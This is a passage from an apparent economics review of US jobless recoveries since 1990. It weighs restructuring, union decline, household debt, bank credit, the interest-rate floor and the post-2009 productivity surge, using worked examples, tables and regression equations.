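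The later record gives the theory little support. The expansion before the 2007–09 recession lasted six years, compared with ten before the 2001 recession, so by this theory jobs should have returned sooner. But employment per head took equally long to start rising both times, although damage from the financial crisis may have hidden the effect. After an even longer expansion ended in February 2020, employment began to rise within three months, but the lockdown makes that episode a poor test of a theory about managers' time.

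Alvarez pointed out that the United States has had too few recessions since the Second World War to settle the matter, and suggested repeating the test in other rich countries.

### Dismissing the weakest workers

Berger (2012), in *Countercyclical Restructuring and Jobless Recoveries*, set out to explain both jobless recoveries and a change in productivity. Output per worker used to be procyclical, rising in booms and falling in recessions, but in the three recessions up to 2009 this pattern disappeared or even reversed. The usual explanation for the old pattern was labour hoarding, in which firms keep more workers than current output needs because firing and rehiring are costly.

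In Berger's model, firms learn only slowly which of their workers are productive. They grow "fat" during booms, as unproductive workers accumulate, and lay those workers off in a recession, so they begin the recovery with better staff than they had at the end of the boom. When they hire again, they cannot tell which applicants will be productive, so they get average workers.

A small example shows how this can delay hiring. A firm has 100 workers, of whom 80 make ten units a day and 20 make five, for a daily total of 900. Orders then fall by a tenth, to 810, and the firm dismisses ten people. If it has to choose by seniority, and seniority is unrelated to output, it loses eight strong workers and two weak ones. If it can choose by performance, and has already identified ten of the weak workers, it loses only those ten.

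| | Dismissal by seniority | Dismissal by performance |
|---|---|---|
| Workers left | 72 strong, 18 weak | 80 strong, 10 weak |
| Units they can make per day | 810 | 850 |
| Rise in orders before the firm must hire | None | 4.9% |
| Workers once orders are back at 900 | 100 | About 96 |

If orders grow by 2.5% a year, the firm that dismisses by performance hires nobody for almost two years. Its output per worker rises from 9 units to 9.4, although nobody works harder and the firm has bought no equipment. Even when orders have fully recovered, it needs about four fewer people than before. One in five of its recruits will be weak, so the surplus starts to build up again.

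As in Koenders and Rogerson's model, the delay depends on the firm not making all its cuts at once. If it had already identified all 20 weak workers, it could have dismissed 18 of them and still filled 810 orders. With no spare capacity left, it would have needed to hire as soon as orders rose. Selective dismissal makes a recovery jobless only if the firm still has spare capacity when the slump ends.

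Berger's full model accounts for 55% of the decline in procyclical productivity and produces a jobless recovery of four quarters after the 2007–09 recession. That delay is realistic because it falls between the eight months payrolls took to reach their low and the 23 months in Jaimovich and Siu's smoothed measure. But the model leaves the remaining 45% of the decline to other causes. Productivity would also rise in a slump if companies cut too many jobs in a panic and rehired later, or if they pressed their remaining staff to work harder.

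### Cheaper firing since the 1980s

Firms had weak workers and distracted managers long before 1990, so restructuring needs a further cause to explain why recoveries changed around then. Koenders and Rogerson argue that firms behave as they always did, and that recoveries look different mainly because expansions have become longer. Berger thinks firms did change their behavior, because the unions' loss of power in the 1980s made it cheaper to dismiss selected workers.

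Union contracts often protect workers by length of service, which forces employers to cut as the firm in the left-hand column of the example does. Berger compared states and industries and found that the tendency of productivity to rise and fall with output weakened more where union coverage fell by a larger percentage. Tyler Cowen quoted this work in *More on countercyclical restructuring and ZMP*, a 2011 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Berger also cites a study of American cement plants by Dunne, Klimek and Schmitz (2010). Labour productivity and total factor productivity both rose significantly immediately after new contracts in the early 1980s gave the plants much more freedom to dismiss workers for poor performance.

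The timing fits, since the recession of 1990–91 was the first after the unions' decline and the first to lead to a jobless recovery. The comparison of states and industries is more informative than the national dates, because many other things changed in the 1980s. But unions may have lost members fastest in industries that were also facing new foreign competitors or installing new machines, and either could have changed how productivity moved over the business cycle. The cement study comes closer to isolating the effect of the contracts, though it shows only that looser rules can raise productivity in one industry, not that they delay hiring after a recession.

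Weaker unions also poorly explain the office layoffs that Caves and Krepps studied, since few managers or secretaries in private companies belonged to a union. Import competition and takeovers are more likely causes. Schreft and Singh, whose 2003 analysis Koenders and Rogerson dispute, offered the broader explanation that more flexible personnel policies changed how firms hire after a recession. If jobless recoveries depend on the cost of dismissal, countries with strict employment protection should have had fewer of them.

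### Workers who add nothing to output

In the most extreme version of the restructuring explanation, some of the people who lost their jobs had been contributing nothing. Cowen called them "zero marginal product" workers, meaning that their employer would produce just as much without them. He wrote on Marginal Revolution that economists had accepted the idea of labour hoarding for years, and that it was odd for it to become controversial once firms began firing the workers they had hoarded.

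Cowen did not mean that all these people were incompetent. Some damage morale, or will disrupt production unless they get a very high salary and the best office. Others could be useful under a skilled supervisor, but skilled supervisors are scarce. This shortage is one possible reason why other employers do not hire the people restructuring firms let go, which Koenders and Rogerson leave unexplained.

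One of the blog's readers asked whether such workers would still add nothing if demand were higher. A worker's value to an employer is the revenue they bring in, which depends on customers as well as skill. The tenth waiter in a half-empty restaurant adds nothing to its takings, but on a full Saturday the restaurant may turn people away without that waiter. Cowen had already written that no one thinks a worker has zero marginal product in every situation. That concession makes the idea more believable, but also much harder to distinguish from the weak-demand explanation.

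The same difficulty affects employers' own reports. Another reader described a finance company with fewer than 100 employees that had dismissed people who brought in less than they earned, rather than cut everyone's pay and risk losing its best staff. The company had avoided such dismissals in good times because they hurt morale and replacements might be no better. But the reader added that the worst performers in a crisis may do well enough in normal times, particularly in an industry that the crisis hits directly. When a manager reports dismissing a poor performer, the poor performance may therefore reflect the worker, the market or both.

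A permanent cut in jobs also does not show that the workers were surplus before the slump. In *The Causes and Consequences of Economic Restructuring*, Figura and Wascher (2008) found that several American industries made large and lasting reductions in employment growth in the early 2000s, which they traced largely to relative demand shocks, in which spending shifts from some industries to others. A telecoms supplier that permanently loses half its orders will not rehire the people it dismissed, however well they worked, so they have to find jobs at firms whose sales are growing.

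## The case for weak demand and damaged credit

A company can also lose half its orders because its customers have less money to spend. It then has no work for the people it laid off until spending recovers, even if it bought no machines to replace them and had no surplus staff before orders fell. According to the weak-demand explanation, this happened across the American economy after 2008.

In this account, house prices fell, and households with large mortgages cut their spending. Banks that had lost money on mortgages lent less. The Federal Reserve could not cut interest rates far enough below zero to offset this, and wages did not fall enough to make hiring much cheaper. Economists disagree about which of these problems did the most damage. Mondragon (2015), in *How does household credit affect employment?*, distinguishes three explanations, based on lost household wealth, the loss of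 credit to firms and the loss of credit to households.

### Households in debt

Suppose a family has a $240,000 mortgage on a house worth $300,000. If house prices fall by 20%, the family loses its $60,000 of equity but still owes the same debt. It can no longer borrow against the house, so it puts off buying a car and eats out less. A family that owns a similar house without a mortgage also loses $60,000, but that is only a fifth of its equity, so it has less reason to cut back.

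House prices fell much further in some counties than in others, so researchers can test whether the loss of housing wealth cost jobs by reducing local spending. If it did, restaurants and shops, which depend on local customers, should have cut the most jobs where housing wealth fell most. Factories that sell to the whole country should have lost orders wherever they were. Mian and Sufi (2014), in *What Explains the 2007–2009 Drop in Employment?*, found that counties with a larger fall in housing net worth (the value of homes minus the debt on them) lost more of these local, or non-tradable, jobs. The construction bust, problems in particular industries, uncertainty about government policy and tighter credit at the time did not explain the result. Factories in the same counties did not expand significantly to hire the people who had lost their jobs.

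This is good evidence that weak demand caused job losses, since cash registers and kitchen equipment did not improve faster where house prices fell. The national total is less certain. In an earlier version of the paper, Mian and Sufi estimated that damage to household finances eliminated almost 4 million jobs, or 65% of those lost in their data. To extend their estimate from local jobs to all jobs, they had to assume that households divide their spending between local and nationally traded goods in fixed proportions. Their data also stop in 2009, so they are better evidence about the fall in employment than about the slow recovery. Mortgage debt could slow a recovery because households need years to pay it down and may spend less until they have.

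Shop and restaurant workers can also lose their jobs when households switch to cheaper versions of what they buy. Jaimovich, whose work with Siu supports the automation explanation, studied this "trading down" with Arlene Wong and Sergio Rebelo. During the recession, spending fell by about 10% at restaurants with table service and about 4% at those where customers order and pay first, which employ roughly half as many people per dollar of sales. Mid-priced clothing shops had 9.2 employees per million dollars of sales and cheap ones had 6.5, so each million dollars of sales that moved to the cheap shops eliminated about three jobs. Such shifts accounted for a quarter to a third of the fall in employment in the industries the three economists analysed. Trading down raises sales per worker even if no shop changes the way it works.

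### Firms without credit

Many firms pay their staff before their customers pay them, and borrow to cover the gap. They also need money for labour hoarding, which means keeping workers during a slump even though there is too little for them to do. A firm that cannot borrow may have to dismiss trained workers it expects to need again.

Lending falls in a recession partly because fewer firms want loans. To separate the banks' troubles from those of their customers, Chodorow-Reich (2014), in *The Employment Effects of Credit Market Disruptions*, compared similar firms that had borrowed from different banks before the crisis. In a shorter account, *The collapse in bank lending in 2008-09 led directly to falling employment*, he gives two reasons why this comparison works. A company is seven times as likely to borrow from its previous lender as it would be if past relationships did not matter,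 so a firm with a damaged bank could not easily switch to another. And the crisis began outside ordinary business lending, so a bank's losses probably had little to do with how well its business customers were doing.

Chodorow-Reich linked the loan records of more than 2,000 firms to confidential employment data. He measured the health of the firms' lenders in several ways, including the lenders' ties to Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, and how closely their share prices followed the value of mortgage securities. Over the year starting just before Lehman's failure, an improvement of two standard deviations in the health of a firm's lenders raised its employment growth by 4.75 percentage points. Firms that had borrowed from the weaker banks had not done worse than other firms in the 2001 recession, which suggests that they were not simply worse companies.

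The effect was large at small and medium firms, but he could not detect one at the largest. He estimates that the loss of credit explains between one-third and one-half of the fall in employment at the small and medium firms in his sample. The estimate assumes that firms with healthy banks were unaffected, which is unlikely. According to the paper's online appendix, they may have gained customers from rivals that could not borrow. They may also have lost sales because people laid off elsewhere spent less. The true share could therefore be higher or lower.

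Mehrotra and Sergeyev (2021) estimate in *Financial shocks, firm credit and the Great Recession* that tighter credit to firms explains at most 18% of the fall in US employment across the whole economy, a much smaller share than Chodorow-Reich's. The two results are compatible because Chodorow-Reich's share excludes the largest firms, which employ many people.

Timing is a harder problem for the credit explanation. Small firms cut a much larger share of their jobs than large ones in the winter of 2008–09, but Chodorow-Reich notes that the difference disappeared in the summer of 2009, when lending between banks stabilized. If the credit squeeze on existing firms was mostly over by then, it explains why employment fell so far, but not why employment kept falling during the recovery.

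Tight credit in 2009 may have held back hiring for several years by stopping people from opening businesses. Mehrotra and Sergeyev find that tight credit reduces employment mainly by preventing job creation, especially at new, young and middle-sized firms. Barth, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Weathering the Great Recession*, find that shrinking workplaces caused the job losses of the recession, while the gains in the recovery came largely from new ones. The effect of businesses never opening would not show up in Chodorow-Reich's sample, which consists of firms that were already borrowing before the crisis.

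### Interest rates at zero and wages that do not fall

In an ordinary recession, the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates until households and firms start to borrow and spend again. Borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is roughly the stated rate minus expected inflation. If people expect inflation of 1.5% and restoring full employment would require a real rate of −4%, the stated rate would have to be −2.5%. Savers would rather hold cash than accept that. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate almost to zero in December 2008 and kept it there for seven years. It also bought bonds to bring down long-term rates, but this was a less certain way to raise spending.

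Lower wages could in principle have led firms to hire more people even if sales stayed the same. But employers rarely cut pay, and when inflation is low, freezing wages does little to reduce their real value.

Galí, Smets and Wouters (2012), in *Slow Recoveries*, estimated the effect of both obstacles using a New Keynesian model, in which prices and wages adjust slowly, so a fall in spending reduces output and employment. They estimated that monetary policy started to hold back output in the second quarter of 2009, which they attributed to the zero limit on interest rates. They also found that wages fell less than past experience would suggest at such high unemployment, and that this added about three percentage points to the unemployment rate well into the recovery.

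The wage estimate can be interpreted another way, because it is the part of wages that the model could not predict from unemployment and inflation. Wages might also have held up because many of the unemployed lacked the skills for the jobs on offer and did not compete for them, as the automation explanation implies. The Danish survey by Bertheau and colleagues also gives reason to doubt that lower pay would have saved many jobs. A general fall in wages could have made matters worse in 2009, because people would have had to repay the same mortgages from smaller incomes.

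### Unemployment after earlier banking crises

In *The Aftermath of Financial Crises* (2009), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared severe banking crises in rich and middle-income countries. On average, output fell by more than 9% over about two years. Unemployment rose by 7 percentage points over more than four years, so it typically kept rising long after output had begun to recover. In *After the Fall* (2010), Carmen and Vincent Reinhart found that after ten of 15 severe crises, unemployment did not return to its pre-crisis level within a decade.

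By this standard, the American slump was fairly mild. Unemployment rose by about five and a half points, from 4.4% in the spring of 2007 to 10% in October 2009. The comparison suggested that a long delay in hiring was normal after a banking crisis and could be explained without automation.

Later research has weakened the idea that financial crises have a typical aftermath. Reinhart and Rogoff had selected severe crises, and historians may be more likely to call a banking problem a crisis when the economy does badly afterwards. Christina and David Romer tried to avoid both problems in *New Evidence on the Aftermath of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries* (2017). They graded financial distress in 24 countries from 1967 to 2012 using reports written at the time. Output fell after crises and stayed lower, but the average loss was moderate, and losses varied greatly between countries. They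 tended to be larger where the distress was more severe and lasted longer.

American history fits the original claim even less well. In *Deep Recessions, Fast Recoveries, and Financial Crises* (2012), Michael Bordo and Joseph Haubrich found that the US economy generally recovered quickly from recessions that involved a financial crisis. The exceptions were the 1930s, the early 1990s and the recovery that began in 2009. The last two fall in the period of jobless recoveries, so something besides banking crises may have slowed American recoveries after 1990.

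### Slow recoveries or jobless ones

Galí and colleagues think "jobless" is the wrong word for all three recoveries. They averaged what happened after the eleven US recessions between the Second World War and 2009, but left the 1980 recession out of the two-year figures.

| Average change after the trough | First year, before 1990 | First year, after 1990 | Two years, before 1990 | Two years, after 1990 |
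|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 7.6% | 2.6% | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| Employment | 2.5% | −0.1% | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| Output per worker | 5.0% | 2.7% | 7.0% | 4.8% |
| Output per hour | 4.3% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Unemployment rate | −1.3 points | +0.5 points | −1.9 points | +0.2 points |

Employment grew much more slowly in recoveries after 1990, but so did output. If firms had become more reluctant to hire at a given rate of growth, output per worker should have risen faster than in earlier recoveries. It rose more slowly, although the difference could be due to chance. Output per hour grew by the same amount over two years in both sets of recoveries.

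They also estimated Okun's law, the rule of thumb that links unemployment to growth, from quarterly data for 1948 to 2011:

change in unemployment rate = 0.24 − 0.27 × growth in output

Both changes are in percentage points per quarter. The relationship was almost the same after 1990, with a coefficient of 0.31 instead of 0.27. The difference is not statistically significant. The equation implies that output has to grow by about 3.6% a year to keep unemployment steady. Given the average first-year growth in the table, unemployment should have fallen by about 1.1 points after the early recessions and risen by about 0.25 points after the later ones. Slower growth therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference in unemployment changes between the two groups. However, the equation covers booms and recessions as well as recoveries, so it could miss a delay that occurs only in the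 first months after a trough.

Jaimovich and Siu reply that growth after a recession must be measured against the output lost. A deep recession leaves more idle factories and workers to bring back into use, so growth should be faster afterwards. Growth of 4% after a 6% fall still leaves output below its old level, while 2% growth is enough for a full recovery from a 1% fall. They therefore count the months until output regains half its loss.

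Galí and colleagues had already considered whether the early recoveries were faster because the recessions before them were deeper. They found that the average loss of output was almost the same in both periods, at 1.85% before 1990 and 1.92% after. But the later average combines one deep recession with two shallow ones. Barth and colleagues put the fall in output in 2007–09 at 4.2%. If both groups measured the loss in the same way, the other two recessions averaged about 0.8%.

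Jaimovich and Siu therefore have a point about 1991 and 2001, when there was little lost output to regain. Their argument is weaker for 2009 because, by their own measure, output took about twice as long to recover as it did after the early recessions. The growth rate of output is also more useful for explaining employment, since firms need more people only when sales grow faster than productivity, however much business they lost in the recession.

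In the Economic Policy Institute paper *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013), Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt also argued that slow economic growth could explain weak job growth without automation. They pointed out that middle-wage occupations had been losing their share of employment since at least the 1950s, in both strong and weak recoveries. If computers were now replacing routine workers and raising demand for skilled ones, high-wage occupations should have kept increasing their share of employment, but that share hardly grew after 2000.

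This counts against the simple account that computers take middle-wage jobs and create high-wage ones. It is weaker evidence against Jaimovich and Siu, who argue from the number of routine jobs per head as well as their share. The stalled growth of high-wage occupations also does not show that demand was the problem, because the restructuring explanation predicts cuts among managers too.

### Why output grew slowly

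Weak employment could itself have slowed output growth, if firms could not find suitable workers or if people who had lost routine jobs spent less. To separate the possible causes, Galí and colleagues used their model to divide the growth of output per head, measured against its trend, among different kinds of shock (unexpected changes that the model does not explain).

| Contribution to growth in the first year, in percentage points | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
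|---|---|---|
| Demand | +1.7 | −1.0 |
| Technology and firms' price margins | +1.5 | +2.8 |
| Wages and labour supply | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Conditions before the recession | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Growth above trend | +2.5 | +0.3 |

The change in demand is larger than the whole slowdown, and better productivity partly offset it. Productivity produced almost all of the limited recovery after the 2007–09 recession, and it contributed more than in any earlier recovery Galí and colleagues studied. People who favour the automation or restructuring explanation would expect this. Galí and colleagues suggest that their model may overstate technology's contribution because it leaves out labour hoarding. Robert Gordon and Hassan Sayed instead attribute the productivity surge of 2009 to excess layoffs by firms that panicked when sales fell.

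The model's "demand" category is also broad. Much of the change comes from investment shocks, which alter how much new equipment and how many new buildings a given amount of spending produces. These shocks count as demand because of their effects on output, prices and wages. Damaged banks could cause such a shock, but so could a lack of profitable projects.

The timing of the shocks does not fit the idea of lasting financial damage very well either. In the main estimates, recession shocks contributed almost as much to growth in the recoveries after 1990 as in earlier ones. The difference came from new shocks during the recovery, which added 2.2 points to growth in the earlier period and subtracted 0.2 points in the later one. But when Galí and colleagues estimated the model separately for the years before and after 1984, the economy recovered from a recession's demand shocks much more slowly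 in the later period. Those estimates fit the idea of lasting damage better, but each period has so few recoveries that it is hard to know which estimates to believe.

### The jobless recoveries of 1991 and 2001

Automation and restructuring could in principle explain all three jobless recoveries, but the first two did not follow a banking collapse like that of 2008.

There was also banking trouble in the early 1990s. More than a thousand savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, failed between 1986 and 1995, and many banks had made bad loans on commercial property. But this was much less severe than 2008, and there was no comparable problem in 2001. Chodorow-Reich's check on the 2001 recession supports this, since firms that borrowed from the banks that later got into trouble lost no more jobs than other firms.

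A better answer is that demand can be weak for other reasons. The Federal Reserve caused the 1981–82 recession by raising interest rates to reduce inflation, and when it cut them, people rushed to buy the houses and cars they had put off buying. The 2001 recession followed a collapse in business investment. Companies that had bought too much computer and telecoms equipment in the late 1990s had little reason to buy more, even when loans were cheap.

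*Magnetic Hill, and the mystery of the jobless recoveries*, a post on the economics blog The Money Illusion, attributes all three slow recoveries to the central bank. It argues that the Federal Reserve had become good at preventing the economy from overheating but remained poor at promoting a brisk recovery, so total spending in dollars grew slowly each time, and employment with it. This argument is circular because it uses slow spending growth as evidence that monetary policy was tight, then uses tight policy to explain the slow growth. Galí and colleagues instead measure policy by how far interest rates departed from the central bank's usual behaviour. On that measure, monetary policy explains about one of the four percentage points by which growth slowed over the first two years of a recovery, and investment explains almost two.

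Panovska (2017), in *What Explains the Recent Jobless Recoveries?*, tested the competing explanations together. She separated lasting changes in output and employment from temporary ones, and treated temporary changes in output as changes in demand. Demand was weak after all three recessions and held employment down. She found no significant evidence that lasting changes, such as the decline of routine jobs, had become more important for employment. Employment was also no further above its trend at the end of long expansions, although Koenders and Rogerson's theory of surplus staff requires it to be.

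Panovska's method probably understates both lasting damage from a crisis and the effects of technology. If the 2008 credit collapse permanently reduced output, for example because new firms never opened, she would not count that loss as demand. She would also not count lasting job losses in places that still had fewer people in work years after spending had recovered.

Panovska also found that weak demand alone did not explain the slow recovery in employment. Before 1984, a demand shock worth 1% of output changed employment by 0.12%. Afterwards, it changed employment by 0.59%. Firms began to treat longer hours as a substitute for hiring, whereas hours and employment had previously moved together. When Panovska combined the later period's demand and other shocks with the pre-1984 responses, employment fell further in recessions but recovered faster. Galí and colleagues found no such change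 in the link between output and unemployment, but they did not separate demand from other causes of growth.

If Panovska is right, slow spending delayed hiring after 1991 and 2001 partly because employers had changed how they respond to it. She suggests that they had better access to temporary staff and could lengthen hours more cheaply, so they could wait to hire permanent employees until they were confident that sales would last. Schreft and Singh make a similar point about flexible personnel policies. On this explanation, a strong rise in demand could still bring the jobs back, but employers would need to see more of it first.

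## What productivity data show: a surge in 2009, then a decade of slow growth

Panovska suggests that employers put off hiring until they are confident that a rise in sales will last. If so, they are short-staffed for a while, and output per hour rises until they hire, then falls back towards its usual path. Automation and restructuring should produce a different pattern, so productivity data from after 2009 can help tell the explanations apart.

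### What each explanation predicts

Suppose productivity usually grows by 1.5% a year but grows by 6.5% in one crisis year. How productivity changes over the next ten years depends on what caused the extra five percentage points of growth.

| Source of the jump | What firms do next | Average growth over the next ten years | Level after ten years, compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing automation | Go on replacing workers with machines | Well above 1.5% | More than 5% higher and still pulling away |
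| Dismissal of surplus staff | Keep the gain but have no more to make | 1.5% | 5% higher |
| Excess layoffs | Rehire the people they turned out to need | About 1.0% | The same |

Excess layoffs are cuts in labour larger than the fall in output would normally cause. They belong with the weak-demand explanation because firms make them when sales collapse and reverse them later.

The predictions overlap. In Berger's model, part of the gain from dismissing weak workers fades when firms start hiring again, because the new hires are average. Automation could also produce a jump followed by slow growth if the recession only brought it forward, as in the model by Kopytov and colleagues. But they estimate that the old trend would have caught up by 2012, so this version of the automation explanation cannot account for slow growth after that.

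### The surge of 2009

Gordon and Sayed (2024) find in *A New Interpretation of U.S. Productivity Growth Dynamics, 1950-2023* that output per hour in American business grew by 6.6% in 2009. From 2010 to 2019 it grew by only 1.1% a year, compared with an average of 2.4% between 1950 and 2009. This was the slowest growth of any decade in their records, which begin in 1889.

In 2007 and 2008, hours worked fell less than output relative to trend, and productivity slipped, as it had in older recessions. The pattern reversed in 2009, when hours fell more than output relative to trend and productivity rose.

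| Growth relative to trend, at annual rates | Output | Hours | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2009, the end of the recession | −6.3% | −10.2% | +3.9% |
| Second half of 2009, the start of the recovery | +1.4% | −3.2% | +4.6% |

The surge looks smaller over the recession as a whole. *Making Do With Less* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2014) uses official figures in which productivity rose by 3.2% between the last quarter of 2007 and the third quarter of 2009. That is about 1.8% a year, only slightly faster than the rate of about 1.5% over the preceding year and a half. Part of the surge therefore made up for weak growth in 2008.

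Gordon and Sayed also built quarterly figures for 17 industries, which show that the turnaround came from three of them.

| Productivity growth | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −3.5% | 10.2% |
| Construction | −0.5% | 10.2% |
| Finance | −4.5% | 14.6% |
| All other industries | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Productivity jumped in these three industries, where demand had fallen most. Car sales, for example, fell at an annual rate of 61% between August 2008 and April 2009. A wave of office automation should have raised productivity in other industries too, since clerks, secretaries and cashiers work in all of them. Restructuring fits the industry figures better than automation does, because the firms that lose the most sales have the strongest reason to reorganise.

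### How far firms cut hours

Because hiring and firing are expensive, hours follow sales with a delay. Gordon and Sayed therefore let the change in hours depend on the change in output in the same quarter and in each of the four quarters before it. They add extra terms for recessions:

h(t) = γ + Σ αᵢ × y(t−i) + Σ βᵢ × r(t−i) × y(t−i) + error, for i = 0 to 4

Here h and y are the growth of hours and output minus their trends, and r is 1 in a recession quarter and 0 otherwise. The α terms measure the normal response of hours to output, and the β terms measure the additional response in a recession. The constant γ is growth in hours that changes in output do not explain. Productivity growth relative to trend is y − h, so explaining it requires no separate theory.

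For 2007–19, the α terms add up to 0.43 and the β terms to 0.84. A 1% fall in output therefore had these effects once firms had had five quarters to respond:

| | Normal times | Recession of 2008–09 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | −0.43% | −1.27% |
| Productivity | −0.57% | +0.27% |

In normal times, a firm whose orders fell by 10% would cut about 4% of its hours and accept lower output per hour. In 2008–09, it would have cut almost 13%, and output per hour would have risen by about 3%.

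Gordon and Sayed think firms cut hours so much because they expected a worse slump than the one that came. But the equation cannot show why firms cut hours. If firms had installed software or dismissed weak workers, hours would also have fallen by more than output, and the β terms could have been just as large. The argument that firms panicked therefore depends on what happened to productivity afterwards.

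### Rehiring and the slow decade

After 2009, hours grew faster than changes in output could explain. Gordon and Sayed attribute the difference to firms rehiring after laying off too many workers. They add a rehiring term to the equation. They assume that rehiring exactly reverses the excess layoffs and that it tapers off in a straight line over ten years, from the third quarter of 2009 to the second quarter of 2019. On these assumptions, about three-quarters of the rehiring happens in the first five years.

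With this term, the unexplained growth in hours almost disappears. The response of hours in the recession hardly changes: they fall by 1.22% for each 1% fall in output, compared with 1.27% without the term. Gordon and Sayed then calculate how productivity would have grown without the excess layoffs and the rehiring.

| Average productivity growth per year | Actual | Without excess layoffs and rehiring |
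|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3.5% | −0.5% |
| 2010–19 | 1.1% | 1.9% |

The layoffs added four percentage points a year to productivity growth for two years, and the rehiring subtracted 0.8 points a year for ten. Both effects total about 8%, but they match because the model requires the rehiring to undo the full effect of the layoffs, so the match is not evidence for the account. Gordon and Sayed prefer 1.5% to 1.9% as the underlying trend, because 1.5% was the average for 2005–19. It was also the rate for 1973–95.

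The rehiring term also helps explain why productivity growth doubled late in the decade, from about 0.9% a year in 2010–16 to 1.8% in 2017–19. When Gordon and Sayed estimated the equation using only data up to 2016, it predicted growth of 1.75% a year for the next three years. Most of the rehiring had ended, which added 0.8 percentage points to the predicted acceleration. Faster output growth added 0.35 points, while a declining trend subtracted 0.26.

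### How well the account holds up

These estimates of the effect rely on a single recession, and nothing in that recession shows directly how long rehiring took. Gordon and Sayed compared seven versions of the equation. The typical error fell from 1.44 percentage points in the version with no terms for the recession or the rehiring to 1.09 in the version with the ten-year taper, but some of that improvement may come from the recession terms alone. The forecast for 2017–19 is also a weaker test than it seems, because it uses a taper that ends in 2019, and Gordon and Sayed chose that length after seeing data for the whole decade.

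Some of the jobs lost in 2009 were probably not excess layoffs. Gordon and Sayed themselves link part of the fall in hours to the end of the housing boom and to Chinese competition, which had been forcing American factories to close since the early 2000s. Construction employment fell by almost 30% between its 2006 peak and the end of 2009. Employers had little reason to reverse such cuts quickly, and closing inefficient plants would have raised average productivity permanently.

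John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, explains the slow decade without reference to rehiring. In a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *I Draw a Different Message from John Fernald's Calculations than He Does…* (2014), he traces the slowdown to industries that produce information technology or use it intensively, and concludes that productivity growth returned to normal after nearly ten years of exceptional gains from computers. The post disputes his timing because Fernald's own estimate of potential output, which is what the economy could produce with normal use of its workers and equipment, grew by 3.2% a year from 2003 to the end of 2007 and by only 1.45% a year afterwards. This break at the start of the recession suggests that the recession contributed to the slowdown.

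The automation explanation is hard to reconcile with either account. Productivity growth did not speed up after the crisis, and if computers had been replacing people faster than before, the industries that use them most should have done best. Even the hypothetical 1.9% is far below the 3.3% a year of 1996–2004, when businesses were adopting personal computers and the internet.

Investment figures also show little sign of machines replacing people on a growing scale. Between 1996 and 2004, growth in capital per hour and improvements in workforce skills together added 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In 2010–16 they added only 0.3 points a year, though some of that drop occurred because rehiring increased hours worked, which by itself lowers capital per hour.

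A supporter of the automation explanation could reply that average productivity may stagnate even while software spreads if the workers it displaces move to jobs with low output per hour, as when a clerk becomes a home care aide. But these workers are employed, so this can explain slow productivity growth much more easily than it can explain a jobless recovery.

The surge of 2009 also looks weaker in total factor productivity (TFP), which adjusts for the rise in capital per hour worked when firms cut staff. Gordon and Sayed estimate that a 1% fall in output during the recession went with a fall of about 0.13% in TFP, whereas labour productivity rose. Better technology and the departure of less productive workers should both have raised TFP, but idle machines reduce it and may have hidden any such gains.

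### The pandemic as a second case

The same pattern returned in 2020. Business productivity grew by 5.6% that year, then fell by 0.5% a year in 2021 and 2022.

A change in the mix of industries exaggerated the first jump in productivity. Hotels and restaurants, where output per hour is low, lost far more work than finance or information technology, whose staff could work from home. Gordon and Sayed illustrate this with two industries. Between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, productivity rose by 13.6% in information services and fell by 26.9% in accommodation. But their combined output divided by their combined hours rose by 47.9%, because hotels' share of the hours shrank. With each industry's weight fixed at its 2019 share of output, the rise is 1.7%.

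Using fixed weights for all 17 industries, Gordon and Sayed find productivity growth of 2.9% in 2020 and 0.6% a year in 2021–23. When they apply the coefficients estimated from 2007–19 to the pandemic recession, their equation gives 2.9% and 0.7%. This is the best evidence for their account, because the coefficients are based only on pre-pandemic data.

It is still not a clean test. They assumed that rehiring took two years this time instead of ten, and it is easier to match a model to the data when the length of the recovery can be chosen afterwards. Governments had also ordered many businesses to close, so it is hard to call the layoffs of 2020 an overreaction by employers.

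The industry figures also fit the theory only partly. In manufacturing, mining, utilities and construction combined, productivity grew by 4.7% in 2020 and then fell by 0.9% a year, as the theory predicts. In services whose staff could work from home, it grew by 3.8% in 2020 and then by another 1.9% a year, so firms there apparently kept their gains. Official statistics may overstate those gains if people used their former commuting time to do unrecorded work. Gordon and Sayed accept that what happened was more complicated than layoffs followed by rehiring. Employ America's *Productivity Analysis* puts overall productivity growth since the pandemic at about 2% a year. But CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that firms can also raise output per hour by cutting surplus hours after a disruption.

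### Harder work or better workers

National statistics cannot show whether output per hour rose because people worked harder or because firms had kept their best staff, as in Berger's model. But Lazear and colleagues had daily records from June 2006 to May 2010 for 23,580 workers at a large American service company.

The company is anonymous, and the three economists describe the work only as similar to jobs such as processing insurance claims. Everyone in the sample did the same kind of task for an hourly wage, at sites in many states, and a computer timed each transaction. Output per hour rose by 5.4% during the recession. The researchers checked in several ways how much of this came from changes in who worked there:

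- Comparing each worker only with his or her own record at other times still gives a rise of 5.4%.
- Among the 1,623 people who stayed for the whole period, the rise was 4.8%.
- Comparing those who left with those who stayed suggests that departures raised productivity by about 1%, while new recruits added 0.45%.

The last calculation gives the highest estimate of the contribution from better staff, 1.45 of the 5.4 points, or 27%. At least 73% of the gain therefore came from people working faster. In an earlier version of the paper, Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2013) put that share at 85% or more.

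Their explanation is that people work harder when losing a job would cost them more. A worker chooses the level of effort, e, that makes the following as large as possible:

G(e) × (W − c(e)/k) + (1 − G(e)) × (1 − u) × R

G(e) is the chance of keeping the job, W is the wage, and c(e)/k is the burden of effort, which is lighter for more able people. A dismissed worker stays unemployed with probability u and otherwise finds another job worth R. When u rises, dismissal becomes worse for the worker, so extra effort becomes worthwhile.

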